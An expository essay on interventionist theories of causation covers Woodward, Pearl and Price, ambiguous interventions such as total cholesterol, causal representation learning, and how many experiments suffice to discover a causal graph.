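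### Does the definition go round in a circle?

Each of the four conditions contains the word "cause" or an equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that critics who called such accounts circular understated their case, because an intervention must meet several causal conditions besides causing a change in X.

Woodward answers that none of these conditions concerns the link from X to Y. To test the drug, the experimenter must know that the coin determines who gets it, that the coin has no effect of its own on recovery, and that patients can't tell the drug from a dummy pill. All of that is causal knowledge, but the experimenter can have it without knowing whether the drug works. If more people then recover in one group than in the other, the experimenter learns something new about the drug's effect. Woodward's answer must be roughly right, because people do discover new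 causes by experiment.

Pearl's definition is more open to the charge of circularity. His intervention on X has to leave all the other mechanisms intact, including any that connect X to Y. Someone who uses the definition to say what it is for X to cause Y therefore seems to have to assume such a mechanism in advance.

Strandin thinks that Woodward's account is viciously circular too, if taken as a definition. On this account, the coin causes a patient to get the drug if some intervention on the coin would change who gets it, but the conditions for that intervention use the word "cause" again. An experimenter can stop there because people know enough about coins, but that knowledge doesn't make the definition any less circular. Strandin considers several weaker things the account might be, including an implicit definition, and concludes that it fails as each of them. Woodward doesn't claim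 to reduce causes to anything non-causal, so the remaining dispute is about how much a non-reductive account can explain.

Defining causes by interventions can separate kinds of cause that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish. Suppose each unit of X raises Y by 6 directly. Each unit of X also raises Z by 2, and each unit of Z lowers Y by 3. The two effects cancel, so no intervention on X alone changes Y, and X isn't a *total cause* of Y. X is still a *direct cause* of Y, because Y rises by 6 if one intervention holds Z fixed while another raises X by one unit.

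Geneticists meet the same problem when an organism has a backup gene. If they switch off the gene that normally produces a trait, the backup becomes active and the trait stays. To see the first gene's effect, they have to keep the backup switched off while they vary the first gene. An agent that tries its actions one at a time could easily conclude that the first gene does nothing.

### Causes that nobody can change

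Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but no free agent can use a continental plate as a means to an end. Menzies and Price, who raised this example, replied that seismologists can move artificial models of the plates. They argued that the real plates resemble the models in their intrinsic, non-causal features, so people can extend the idea of a cause from the models to the plates. Woodward objected that a small model may leave out processes that become important at full scale. The model therefore has to resemble the plates in having the same causes at work, but causation is what Menzies and Price were trying to explain.

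Price replied that Woodward has the same problem. Everyone believes there are causes inside the sun, where no one will ever intervene, and Menzies and Price can use whatever reasoning Woodward uses to reach that belief. This is a fair defence of Price's later view, but not of the original plan to explain causation in non-causal terms, because Woodward wasn't trying to do that.

M1 to M4 don't mention people, so a natural event can meet them. Scientists call such an event a natural experiment. A causal claim can also be true even if no one carries out the intervention, because the claim is about what would happen if the intervention took place. This leaves open the cases in which neither a person nor a natural event could bring the intervention about.

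Almost everybody accepts that the moon's pull causes the tides. To change that pull, one would have to move the moon or alter its mass, and any physical process that did so, such as the approach of another massive body, might well pull on the sea too, which would violate M2. Pearl can simply set the moon's pull to a new value. Woodward answers that an intervention doesn't have to be physically possible if we can work out from a well-supported theory what would follow from it, as we can for the tides from Newton's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* adds that physicists often reason about a force concentrated at a single point. Presumably no real force is like that, but the mathematics is sound and the predictions make sense.

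Marcellesi regards this as the main weakness of the approach. Woodward has to include interventions that are merely possible, because otherwise many true claims about causes that no one has ever manipulated would count as false. But he must then say in which sense these interventions are possible, and Marcellesi sees no easy way to fix the account.

The choice affects which things count as causes. Suppose an equation makes whether an animal has warm blood depend on what kind of animal it is. If setting a variable is enough for an intervention, we can set the animal to "kitten" instead of "lizard", and being a kitten causes warm blood. On the stricter view, this is not an intervention, because nobody has a coherent idea of turning a lizard into a kitten, and a biologist would do better to look for the genes that control body temperature. Pairs of entangled particles are a similar case in physics.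 A conservation law lets us calculate one particle's spin from the other's, so an account that requires only setting seems to make the relation causal. Yet no one can use one spin to control the other, and most physicists deny that either causes the other.

### No causation without manipulation

Some statisticians were much stricter about what counts as a cause. In 1986, Paul Holland defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation", and he and Donald Rubin doubted that claims about the effects of race or gender had a clear meaning. Part of the appeal of this view is psychological. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), Pearl's blog, quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele on how easily people can imagine a patient taking pill A instead of pill B while everything else stays the same. It is harder to imagine only yesterday's temperature being ten degrees lower, because much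 else would have had to be different.

Obesity is a harder case than race, because people can change their weight. But they can do it in many ways, such as dieting, exercising or having surgery, and these don't all have the same effect on lifespan. So there may be no single answer to what would happen if someone were less obese.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that factors like these have consequences whether or not they fit the picture of an experiment. A structural causal model can contain a variable for obesity, with an arrow to death, and also separate variables for diet and surgery, each with its own side effects. It then gives one answer for obesity itself and another for each way of reducing it. On Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, Pearl complained that the founders of econometrics would have written

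damage = f(earthquake intensity, other factors)

without a moment's hesitation, while followers of Rubin would spend weeks debating whether anyone can assign an earthquake as a treatment.

*On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) addresses what do(obesity) means if nobody can do it, and gives three uses for such an expression. The expression provides a theoretical limit on what future treatments could achieve, and it constrains the effects of actions that people can already take. It can also serve as a step in a calculation, as in the previous section, where the do-calculus derivation introduced do(a) only to reach a formula for something else.

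The constraint makes the expression testable, as an invented example shows. Suppose each kilogram of body weight adds one point to blood pressure, for everyone, and that separate effects add up. If a diet takes off five kilograms and works only by reducing weight, it must lower blood pressure by five points. If blood pressure falls by eight points in a trial, either the figure for weight is wrong or the diet does something else as well, perhaps by cutting salt. The trial therefore tests the claim about weight, together with the assumption that the diet works only by reducing weight, even though nobody changed weight alone.

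I find no such test for "being a kitten", and race is somewhere in between. Experimenters can change the name on a job application, so they can measure the effect of *perceived* race on hiring. It is much less clear what would be held constant if a person had been of another race since birth. Pearl's approach requires someone to write down the other variables and the arrows, which at least makes the disagreement explicit. Obesity presents a smaller version of the same problem. If losing fat and losing muscle have different effects, weight is too coarse a variable, and adding arrows for diet and surgery won't fix that.

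Pearl accepts one limit, which he stated in his 1996 lecture: "If you wish to include the whole universe in the model ...". Scientists normally model one piece of the world, and interventions come from outside that piece. A model of the whole universe leaves nothing outside to intervene. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger objected that one can still imagine the whole universe in a different state now and use the laws of physics to work out its later state. A setting intervention requires nothing more, so Pearl's remark depends on a stricter idea of intervention than his own definition.

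### Whether causes depend on who is acting

Somebody draws the line between the piece under study and the rest, and Price built his later view on this. He argued that when people deliberate, they separate what they can decide from what they must take as given. Anything they could know before choosing counts as given, because nobody can treat the same fact both as information for a decision and as something the decision will settle. Acting fixes something that was not yet fixed, so which events look like causes depends on what an agent can know before it acts and what it can control.

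Price's most extreme example is an agent in a region of the universe where disorder grows in the opposite direction in time to ours. It would remember what we call the future and try to influence what we call the past. Where we would say that a spark caused a fire, it would say that the fire caused the spark. According to Price's view, *causal perspectivalism*, neither side is mistaken. He compares "cause" to "foreigner", a word that people on each side of a border apply to those on the other. Foreigners are real, and there are facts to discover about them, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking.

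Woodward argued that any view on which causal relations depend on us gives people god-like powers. He also wondered why evolution would equip animals to distinguish causes from correlations if the distinction weren't there in nature. Price answered both points by analogy with words such as "here" and "now". Nobody thinks that using these words creates places or times, and an animal needs the concepts they express to find its way around, even though no map of the world marks a spot as "here".

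M1 to M4 can't settle the disagreement about the spark, because they use the word "cause", and the reversed agent could apply them with every arrow pointing the other way. But the example shows only that the *direction* of causation might depend on the agent, since both agents would still agree that the spark and the fire are connected and that the barometer's needle and the storm are not.

Price also borrows a more ordinary example from Woodward. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have brought some, but people don't blame the death on the stranger's absence, because they never regarded the visit as a serious possibility. Woodward accepts that this makes causal judgements slightly subjective. Two people who consider different variables may disagree about whether to call the stranger's absence a cause, but they can still agree that a visit would have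 saved the patient. An agent trying to save the patient only needs to know what they agree on.

In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) tried to support Price's view with physics. They describe a machine with sensors, actuators, a memory and a learning component, powered by an outside energy source. Its actuators do work on the world, and the world does work on its sensors, which gives the machine a built-in difference between acting and observing.

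In Milburn and Shrapnel's example, the machine fires particles at a small energy barrier. Fast particles get over it and never return, while slow ones bounce back. At first the machine fires both kinds equally often. It records a 1 whenever it fires a slow particle and another 1 whenever a particle comes back, and it gets a reward for each return. It learns to fire almost nothing but slow particles. An outside observer who can't read the machine's memory sees only a heat source that has become more orderly and now warms the far side of the barrier more slowly. Milburn and Shrapnel conclude that causal relations are relations between the machine's own records of what it did and what it sensed.

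The example answers the objection that an agent's point of view must be human, since nothing in the machine resembles human experience. It gives less support to the rest of Price's view. Milburn and Shrapnel call causal relations perspectival because two identical machines will almost certainly have different records. But both machines will learn that slow particles come back, and slow particles would bounce off the barrier even if no machine kept records.

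Woodward distinguishes three kinds of agent. The first learns only what follows from its own actions, the second also sees that the same connection holds when others act, and the third also sees that it holds in nature when nobody acts. Milburn and Shrapnel's particle machine needs only the first ability to earn its reward. An agent of the third kind could also learn by watching a stray particle roll back from the barrier, which the machine can't do. Price thinks this distinction is a real advance on his paper with Menzies.

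### What acting adds to watching

Strandin's thesis began with a disagreement at a seminar. Strandin said that people expect an explanation only for regularities that have survived attempts to break them, as in an experiment. Several people replied that experimenters differ from passive observers only in what they see, and that manipulation itself contributes nothing.

Strandin came to reject both this view and the idea that manipulation defines causation. Strandin keeps only a sufficient condition from Woodward's account, roughly that if Y changes when an intervention changes X, then X causes Y, and treats it as a rule for drawing conclusions from interventions. On this reading, manipulation explains how people find out about causes, and the word "cause" refers to something they encounter in experience and doesn't need a definition to be meaningful.

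The weather station shows why the rule needs more than a list of readings. Suppose a clerk adds the hundred days on which the motor held the needle high to the thousand days of ordinary records, without noting the motor. The new entries look like any others and would only make the barometer seem less reliable. Someone who knows what moved the needle can use the same entries as evidence that the needle doesn't affect the weather. To do this, the clerk would need to know both that the motor was running and that it ran regardless of the pressure. Strandin's opponents could reply that observing the motor is enough, but the second fact is causal knowledge of the kind M3 requires.

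An agent often knows this about its own actions without having to work it out. Woodward suggests that people tend by default to treat their voluntary actions as interventions, and whatever changes soon afterwards as an effect. People can feel that they have done something deliberately, as when they pour milk into coffee instead of spilling it, and deliberate actions meet the conditions often enough for the habit to be useful. It sometimes gives people the illusion that they caused a change that would have happened anyway. But a baby with a string from its leg to a mobile can discover, without knowing M1 to M4, that kicking makes the mobile move.

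## Matching an agent's actions to the variables of a model

A robot that uses a causal model needs a list of variables, but its motor commands don't refer to those variables. Lansdell (2020) pointed out in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents* that an agent's actions are usually movements of its own body, and that none of them has the form "intervene on X". For example, a robot arm can turn a joint by ten degrees, but someone still has to work out whether this sets one variable in the model, several or none.

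Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, compare the problem to a box with a row of knobs and a row of dials. Turning the third knob moves several dials. It may act on one dial, which then affects the others, or on all of them directly. Opening the box and following the wires could settle this for an electrical device, but not for a variable such as a country's national product, which has no wires. Even in the electrical device, tracing a wire from a knob to a dial is no easier than tracing one between two dials.

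### One action, several variables

Some actions cannot change just one variable. The hours a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise always takes an hour from something else. No experiment can separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of the lost hour.

Other actions are ambiguous, like losing weight, which people can do in ways that have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, used the example of total cholesterol and heart disease. Total cholesterol includes LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, put simplified numbers on the example. LDL and HDL vary independently, each with variance 1, total cholesterol is their sum, and

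heart disease score = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

In the records, people whose total cholesterol is one unit lower have a score half a unit lower on average. A model with a single arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease therefore predicts that lowering the total by one unit will lower the score by half a unit. What happens depends on how someone lowers it:

| Action | Change in total cholesterol | Change in heart disease score |
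|---|---|---|
| Lower LDL by 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Lower HDL by 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Lower both by ½ | −1 | −½ |

Only the last action has the predicted effect. A defender of the model could say that the other two weren't really interventions on total cholesterol, since they also changed how heart disease depends on it. This sounds reasonable, but the same argument can be used to explain away any model's failed predictions.

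### Omar, Sofia and do(B = 5)

Jørgensen and colleagues show the problem in a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. He knows that nothing confounds them, but not which causes the other. The numbers fit B = A + noise and A = B/2 + noise equally well.

Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to carry out do(B = 5) and predicts that A will keep varying around 0. If B caused A instead, A would average 2.5.

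On Omar's first attempt, A averages 2 and B varies around 0. Sofia points out that he hasn't fixed B at 5. On his second attempt, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia says that he has intervened on A as well. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A varies around 0 as before, and Sofia says that she was right.

Her mistake is her response to the second attempt. If an action counts as do(B = 5) only when it leaves A's distribution unchanged, then her prediction that A's distribution won't change can't fail, even if B causes A.

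A colleague who thinks that B causes A could use the same defence, and explain the third result by saying that Omar must have cut A off from B and so intervened on both. Neither of them has to give up their model, because the same joint probabilities fit either causal direction, as they did for the needle and the pressure. Whatever Omar does, each of them can write the result as a product in their preferred order, see which factors changed, and say that he intervened on those variables.

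The same holds for larger models. If a graph lacks some arrows, an action may create a correlation that the graph rules out, but a defender of the model can say that the action was not an intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule every model that fits the observations passes every experimental test.

### Four reasonable rules

To find out where the reasoning goes wrong, Jørgensen and colleagues separate four things that people usually run together:

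- a set of actions, each of which produces some distribution of raw data, such as pixels (leaving the system alone counts as one of the actions);
- a *representation*, which computes the variables of interest from the raw data;
- a causal model of those variables;
- an *interpretation*, a rule that assigns to each action the interventions it counts as, if any.

A model is *interventionally valid* if every action that counts as an intervention produces the distribution that the model predicts for that intervention. Validity therefore depends on both the model and the interpretation, so a failed prediction may be due to an error in either.

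Four rules for a good interpretation look hard to deny:

1. If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. An action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller happens to be considering.
4. An action that creates dependences the graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

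Together, however, they lead back to Sofia's rule. Suppose an action counts as intervention d. By rule 4, its result fits the graph, so the model predicts exactly that result for some intervention b, perhaps one on every variable. Once b is added to the list of interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by rule 1 and still counts as d by rule 3. By rule 2, the model must then predict the same result for b and d, so its prediction for d was also correct. If an action changes the distribution and counts as an intervention, its result must therefore match the model's prediction.

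This proof uses only the distributions of the model's variables, but experimenters usually know more. Woodward replied to the charge of circularity that an experimenter can know how a coin toss assigns a drug without knowing whether the drug works. Similarly, if Sofia knew how Omar had set B, she could decide whether the attempt was good before looking at A. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that successful science depends on restrictions like these, which come from protocols, background knowledge and convention. They want people to state them, because a model makes no testable predictions about actions without them.

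They expect the problem to grow as language models propose experiments, human scientists carry them out, and the models judge the results. The scientists and the models may not agree on what it means to intervene on B only. Experiments *on* language models can be ambiguous too. Developers can try to make a model more honest by training it with human feedback or on a written set of principles, and there is no agreement on whether these are the same intervention. Setting the activation of one artificial neuron is a much clearer intervention, because the program specifies which neurons feed into which.

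### Giving up one of the rules

Jørgensen and colleagues describe five interpretations that avoid the circle, each of which breaks at least one rule. One counts only *perfect* interventions, which cut a variable off from its parents but may give it random values. A variable that still depends on its parents counts as untouched, even if the way it depends on them has changed. This breaks rule 1, because an action that behaves exactly like a soft intervention no longer counts as one.

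Under this interpretation, lowering LDL by one unit is an intervention on total cholesterol alone, since heart disease still varies with total cholesterol afterwards. The model with one arrow predicts a change of −½ in the heart disease score, but the actual change is −2, so the experiment refutes the model. A model with separate variables for LDL and HDL passes the same test. The drawback is that a correct model can fail the test if some action cuts one variable off from its parents and also changes how another variable depends on its parents.

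Under another interpretation, an action counts as do(B = 5) if it sets B to 5, whatever else it changes. Omar's second attempt, which set A to 1 and B to 5, therefore counts as both do(B = 5) and do(A = 1), which breaks rule 2. Sofia's and her colleague's predictions both fail. A correct model is sure to avoid rejection only if every available action directly affects just one variable, so an agent whose actions directly affect several could end up rejecting every model it considers.

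For total cholesterol and heart disease, no causal graph is valid under this second interpretation. Reversing the arrow doesn't help. Lowering LDL by half a unit lowers the heart disease score by 1, so it counts as an intervention on heart disease. The reversed model then predicts that total cholesterol will fall by 1/6, but it falls by 1/2. Leaving out the arrow doesn't work either, because the two variables are correlated. People who search for causal graphs generally assume that a valid one exists, which is false here.

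A third approach counts only the simplest action that brings about an intervention. Suppose someone asks how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week would affect their heart. A study whose participants smoked but also started a hard exercise routine wouldn't answer the question, because there are simpler ways to take up smoking. This approach is probably closest to how people ordinarily think, but it requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't come from the model under test.

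Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which that measure determines whether a model is right. A figure can move to one of six positions, with 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Odd positions earn a reward of +1 and even ones −1. When the figure picks positions at random, it earns +1 on two thirds of its trips to the left, so a model with an arrow from side to reward predicts the same for do(left). The model is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick any left-hand position at random. If the simplest way is the one with the fewest steps, the figure always goes to position 2 and earns −1, so the model is wrong.

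The other two interpretations are less useful. One of them can refute only graphs that lack an arrow between at least one pair of variables. The other breaks rule 3, and Jørgensen and colleagues offer it only to show that rule 3 doesn't follow from the other rules.

### Starting from the actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia work in the opposite direction. They take a set of *elementary actions* as given and define the causal graph from it. A graph is valid if each elementary action changes how at most one variable depends on its parents, and if there are such actions for every variable. With two variables, X causes Y if every elementary action is of one of two kinds:

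- it changes P(X) and preserves P(Y | X); or
- it preserves P(X) and changes P(Y | X).

They illustrate this with a track on which a child releases a ball from some height, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to release the ball higher up, which changes the heights but not the speed that each height produces. Moving the light barriers along the track changes the measured speed for a given height but not the heights. Each of these changes takes one action, but changing the distribution of speeds while keeping the distribution of heights for each speed would take exactly matched changes to both the child's behaviour and the barriers. It follows from this asymmetry that height causes speed.

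Their deliberately strange example uses an urn that holds 10 blue balls and 10 red ones. An agent can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and it can add or remove a red ball.

| Action | Blue | Red | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | red = 20 − blue |
| Swap a red ball for a blue one | 11 | 9 | red = 20 − blue |
| Add a red ball | 10 | 11 | red = 21 − blue |

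Swapping changes the number of blue balls and preserves the relation, while adding a red ball changes the relation but not the number of blue balls. By the definition, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red balls. The agent can also change only the number of blue balls, but this takes two steps: adding a red ball and then swapping it for a blue one.

A second agent can make the same swaps, but it can add and remove blue balls instead of red ones. For this agent, red causes blue. The swap is physically the same for both agents, but it is an intervention on blue for the first and on red for the second. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this may be worrying, and show that in a longer chain of colours, switching the end at which the agent can add or remove balls reverses every arrow.

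The two agents would agree on how many balls of each colour are in the urn after any sequence of actions. They disagree only about the arrow, which here summarises what an agent can do in one step. If a third agent could swap balls and also add or remove balls of both colours, neither arrow would fit, because adding a blue ball would change the number of blue balls and the relation at once. This supports Price's view that causal direction can depend on what an agent controls, at least for variables like these.

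A more realistic case involves averages. Suppose X drives Y in one town and Y drives X in another, and two agents see only the averages over both towns. The agent that can act only in the first town will find that average X causes average Y, and the one that can act only in the second will find the reverse. They can settle the disagreement by measuring each town separately, just as doctors can by measuring LDL and HDL.

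The causal arrow between two variables can reverse even for a single agent when conditions change. In a hutch with plenty of food, an extra rabbit raises the total eaten but not the amount per rabbit, while an appetite stimulant raises both, so the amount per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, an extra rabbit lowers the amount per rabbit but not the total, while more food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

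An agent's set of actions can hide a real causal direction. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two switches, where the first influences the second and they agree 60 percent of the time. An agent has four actions. Two of them fix the second switch and also make the first agree with it 60 percent of the time. The other two fix the first switch and randomise the second. An agent with only these actions would conclude that the second switch influences the first. This happens only if the actions match the system's own statistics exactly, so it is unlikely to occur by accident.

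Jørgensen and colleagues also object to requiring an action for every variable. In the hospital example, doctors can change who gets the treatment, but perhaps nobody can change how many patients are severely ill or how recovery depends on illness and treatment. The definition would make the hospital's graph invalid because these actions are missing, even though the graph correctly predicts the effects of a new treatment policy because those two things stay fixed. The definition could drop this requirement without much loss. It is harder to say what makes an action elementary, a question Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave to be answered from outside their theory.

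### Learning what to act on

The agents described so far knew which variables to consider. A robot with a camera receives pixels and has to find both the variables and the actions that affect them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) discusses one earlier attempt to learn part of this, a 2011 model by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum that used perception and signs of agency to learn which events play the role of interventions.

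Lansdell used *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many short tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. In each trial, three lights followed one of two patterns. In the chain, the first light triggered the second, which then triggered the third. In the delayed fork, the first light triggered the second after one step and the third after two. The lights usually came on in the same order in both patterns. But if something switched on the second light without the first, the third followed only in the chain.

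The network earned a reward for naming the right pattern, but could not do so when it only watched the undisturbed lights. When it could switch the lights on itself, or saw a signal whenever something else switched them on, it solved the task after a few thousand trials. Lansdell then replaced the lights with three blurred pixels in a small image. The network again needed a few thousand trials when it could act or see the signals, but nearly fifty thousand when disturbances occurred without a signal.

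In these tasks, the network had the advantage that its actions switched the lights directly. In the last task, it instead controlled a grey square in a five-by-five-square room with a button on each of three walls and a door in the fourth. Only one button opened the door in each trial. For 20 steps, the network watched a white square bounce around at random and sometimes open the door. It then had to move the grey square to the correct button and from there to the spot beside the open door within 10 steps, which was too few to try the buttons one by one.

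After about 200,000 trials, the network succeeded most of the time. It had learned to use its own movements to reproduce an effect it had only watched, and it couldn't have done so by copying the white square's random path. But the room's layout never changed, so the network may have learned only to go to where the white square was when the door opened. Lansdell acknowledges that the study did not test whether the network could divide a scene into objects and learn to manipulate each one.

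### Recovering hidden variables from interventions

*Causal representation learning* treats the same problem mathematically. It assumes that hidden variables Z, linked by a causal graph, produce the observed data X through an unknown *mixing function*. The learner sees X under several interventions on Z and tries to recover the variables and the graph. The variables and the graph are *identifiable* if the distributions of X determine them.

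Suppose one sensor gives Z₁ + Z₂ and another gives Z₁ − Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and have the same normal distribution. The two readings are then also independent, so a learner that only observes could mistake them for the underlying variables. But an action that raises Z₁ by 1 raises both readings by 1, while an action that raises Z₂ by 1 raises the first reading by 1 and lowers the second by 1. If the learner assumes that each action changes one variable, it can recover Z₁ as half the sum of the readings and Z₂ as half the difference.

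The learner's success depends mostly on that assumption. If an action instead raised Z₁ and Z₂ by ½ each, only the first reading would change, and the learner would mistake that reading for a variable.

Learners can't recover the names or units of the hidden variables. The usual aim, as *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) explains, is to recover them up to relabelling and rescaling:

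Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j)),

where Z* stands for the true variables, π puts them in a different order, and each ψ_j is a function that can be reversed. Sometimes a learner can recover only blocks of variables, and cannot separate the variables within a block.

How well an agent can recover the underlying variables from its observations depends on the interventions. Suppose Z₁ causes Z₂ and the observations are linear mixtures of the two. A soft intervention on Z₂ is also a soft intervention on Z₁ + Z₂, so the data fit either variable. A hard intervention on Z₂ makes it independent of Z₁, but Z₁ + Z₂ still depends on Z₁, so only Z₂ fits. Squires and colleagues showed in 2023 that, with linear mixing and a hard intervention on each variable in turn, the variables are identifiable up to relabelling and rescaling.

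Other results relax one of these assumptions and usually strengthen another. A survey in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists several:

- The mixing can be nonlinear if the hidden model is linear with bell-curve noise and each intervention has a single target, which the learner doesn't need to know.
- An intervention can have several unknown targets if the mixing is linear.
- The learner can use pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention, if the outside influences are the same in both.

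The last of these may suit a robot that takes a picture before and after each movement, provided little else changes in between.

Several results assume that the learner knows which interventions share a target but not what the targets are. This assumption is stronger than it looks. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that it amounts to knowing every target up to relabelling, since the learner can group the interventions by target and label each group.

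Most of this theory assumes unlimited data. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, gave guarantees for finite samples in a setting with linear mixing. Their method recovers the graph, the variables and the intervention targets. They also showed that the number of interventions need only grow with the logarithm of the number of variables, even when each intervention has several unknown targets that were not carefully chosen. So few could be enough because ten interventions can target a variable in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations, which is enough to give each of a thousand variables its own.

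Even perfect recovery of the variables and the arrows between them doesn't guarantee that the model will predict the effects of new actions. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which A causes B, and each unit of A raises B by ½. One action raises A by 1, so B rises by ½. Another cuts B off from A and sets B's average to 1. A learner that observes linear mixtures of A and B can recover both variables and the arrow between them. But a third action raises both A and B by 1. Under either the perfect-intervention rule or the rule that ignores what else changed, this counts as the same intervention on A as the first action, so the model wrongly predicts that B will rise by only ½. To exclude such cases, the learner would need to assume something about every action it might take, and it can't test that assumption with data from the first two actions.

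## What interventions reveal and how to choose the next one

An agent that has the right list of variables and knows which of its actions sets which variable still has to find the arrows between them. Observation rules out many graphs and can reveal the direction of some arrows. Interventions can determine the rest, but each one takes time or money, so the agent needs a way to decide which to try first.

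### What observation leaves open

Two variables are *adjacent* if an arrow joins them in either direction. A *collider* is a variable with arrows pointing into it from two others, like the flame of the grill. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (Hauser and Bühlmann, 2011) starts from a theorem that Thomas Verma and Pearl proved in 1990. Two graphs are in the same Markov equivalence class if and only if they have the same adjacencies and the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not adjacent.

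If A is adjacent to B and B to C, but A is not adjacent to C, there are four possible graphs:

- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C
- A → B ← C

By the rules for blocked paths, A and C are independent given B in the two chains and the fork, but not when B is a collider. We can therefore identify the collider by observation, but we can't distinguish the chains and the fork from one another this way.

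*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) describes the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding the equivalence class. The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between two variables if they are independent given some set of the others. It then marks the colliders and works out which other directions follow. For example, if it has found that A → B, and C is linked to B but not to A, then the link between B and C must be B → C, because C → B would make B a collider that the algorithm would already have found.

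### What an intervention adds

Suppose the agent sets B by tossing a coin, which cuts any arrows into B. If C still varies with B, the arrow is B → C. Otherwise it must be C → B, since observation has already shown that the two are adjacent. An intervention on one variable therefore orients every edge that touches it, and it may also orient edges further away. In a chain A–B–C–D with no colliders, finding that B → C also shows that C → D.

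Hauser and Bühlmann turned this into a general criterion. For each experiment, they delete the arrows into the variables that the experimenter sets. Two graphs are *interventionally equivalent* if they have the same adjacencies and colliders before the deletions, and the same adjacencies after the deletions for each experiment. Intervening on A deletes nothing from A → B → C, but it removes the edge between A and B from the other chain and from the fork. It can therefore identify A → B → C, but can't tell the other two graphs apart. Intervening on B leaves different edges in each graph, so it can tell all three apart.

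The criterion applies only if, for every variable, at least one experiment leaves that variable alone. Suppose someone randomises X in every trial and finds that Y doesn't respond. Either Y causes X or the two are unrelated, but randomising X removes any influence Y has on it, so these trials can't distinguish the two cases. Observing the undisturbed system or randomising Y would settle it.

Jin Tian and Pearl had already proved in 2001 that the same criterion holds for soft interventions, provided each affects a single variable.

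### Faithfulness and hidden confounders

These methods assume *faithfulness*: every independence in the data comes from the graph's structure, not from effects that cancel out. In an earlier example, X raised Y by 6 directly and lowered it by 6 through Z. X and Y are then uncorrelated, so the PC algorithm removes the link between them. Because X and Y are dependent given Z, the algorithm also makes Z a collider, X → Z ← Y, which reverses the true arrow from Z to Y. An agent that then randomised Z would see Y respond and could discover the mistake.

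Exact cancellation has zero probability if effect strengths are drawn at random. Near-cancellation is common enough to cause trouble in small samples, so Deb and colleagues discard any test model in which a relevant partial correlation is below 0.1. The argument from probability is also weaker for a thermostat or an organism with a backup gene, because engineering or natural selection produced the cancellation.

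The other usual assumption is that there are no hidden confounders. Suppose a hidden variable causes both A and B, but A and B don't affect each other. An agent that makes this assumption randomises A and sees no response in B. Since A and B were correlated in its records, it wrongly concludes that B causes A. It will learn that something else connects them only if it also randomises B and sees no response in A.

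Hidden confounders can also make two variables look adjacent when they are not. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) discuss such a case in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. Suppose a hidden variable causes both B and C in the chain A → B → C. A affects C only through B, but knowing B doesn't make A and C independent, because B is a collider between A and the hidden variable. Randomising A can't show whether A also affects C directly, but randomising B can, because A and C then become independent. An agent that randomised A and then C would still need a third experiment, on B.

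### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt and colleagues asked how many experiments it takes to find the whole graph when both assumptions hold. They looked at what each experiment reveals about a pair of variables:

- If the experiment randomises exactly one of them, it tests whether that one causes the other.
- If it randomises neither, it shows only whether they are adjacent.
- If it randomises both, it reveals nothing about the pair.

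Every pair of variables needs at least one test of direction, which randomises one variable and checks whether the other responds. A variable that doesn't respond might be a cause of the randomised one or unconnected to it, so every pair also needs a second test. This can be either a test of adjacency or a test of direction that randomises the other variable.

When each experiment can randomise only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to determine the causal structure of N variables, if N is greater than 2. In the worst case, no strategy works with fewer, even if it chooses each experiment based on earlier results. The worst case occurs when every pair of variables is adjacent and the agent happens to start with the variable furthest downstream and work upwards. Each variable it randomises then has no effect on those it hasn't yet tried.

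An agent that can randomise any number of variables at once needs far fewer experiments than one that can randomise only one at a time. Suppose eight variables are numbered in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable with a 1 in the first place, the second those with a 1 in the second place, and the third those with a 1 in the third. Any two numbers differ in at least one place, so at least one experiment tests the direction between each pair. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, so the agent also needs a round of pure observation. In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough for N variables, and in the worst case they are necessary. For 1,000 variables this is 10 experiments, compared with 999 when randomising one variable at a time.

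If an experiment can randomise at most k variables, where k is less than half of N, the figure is

(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂(k).

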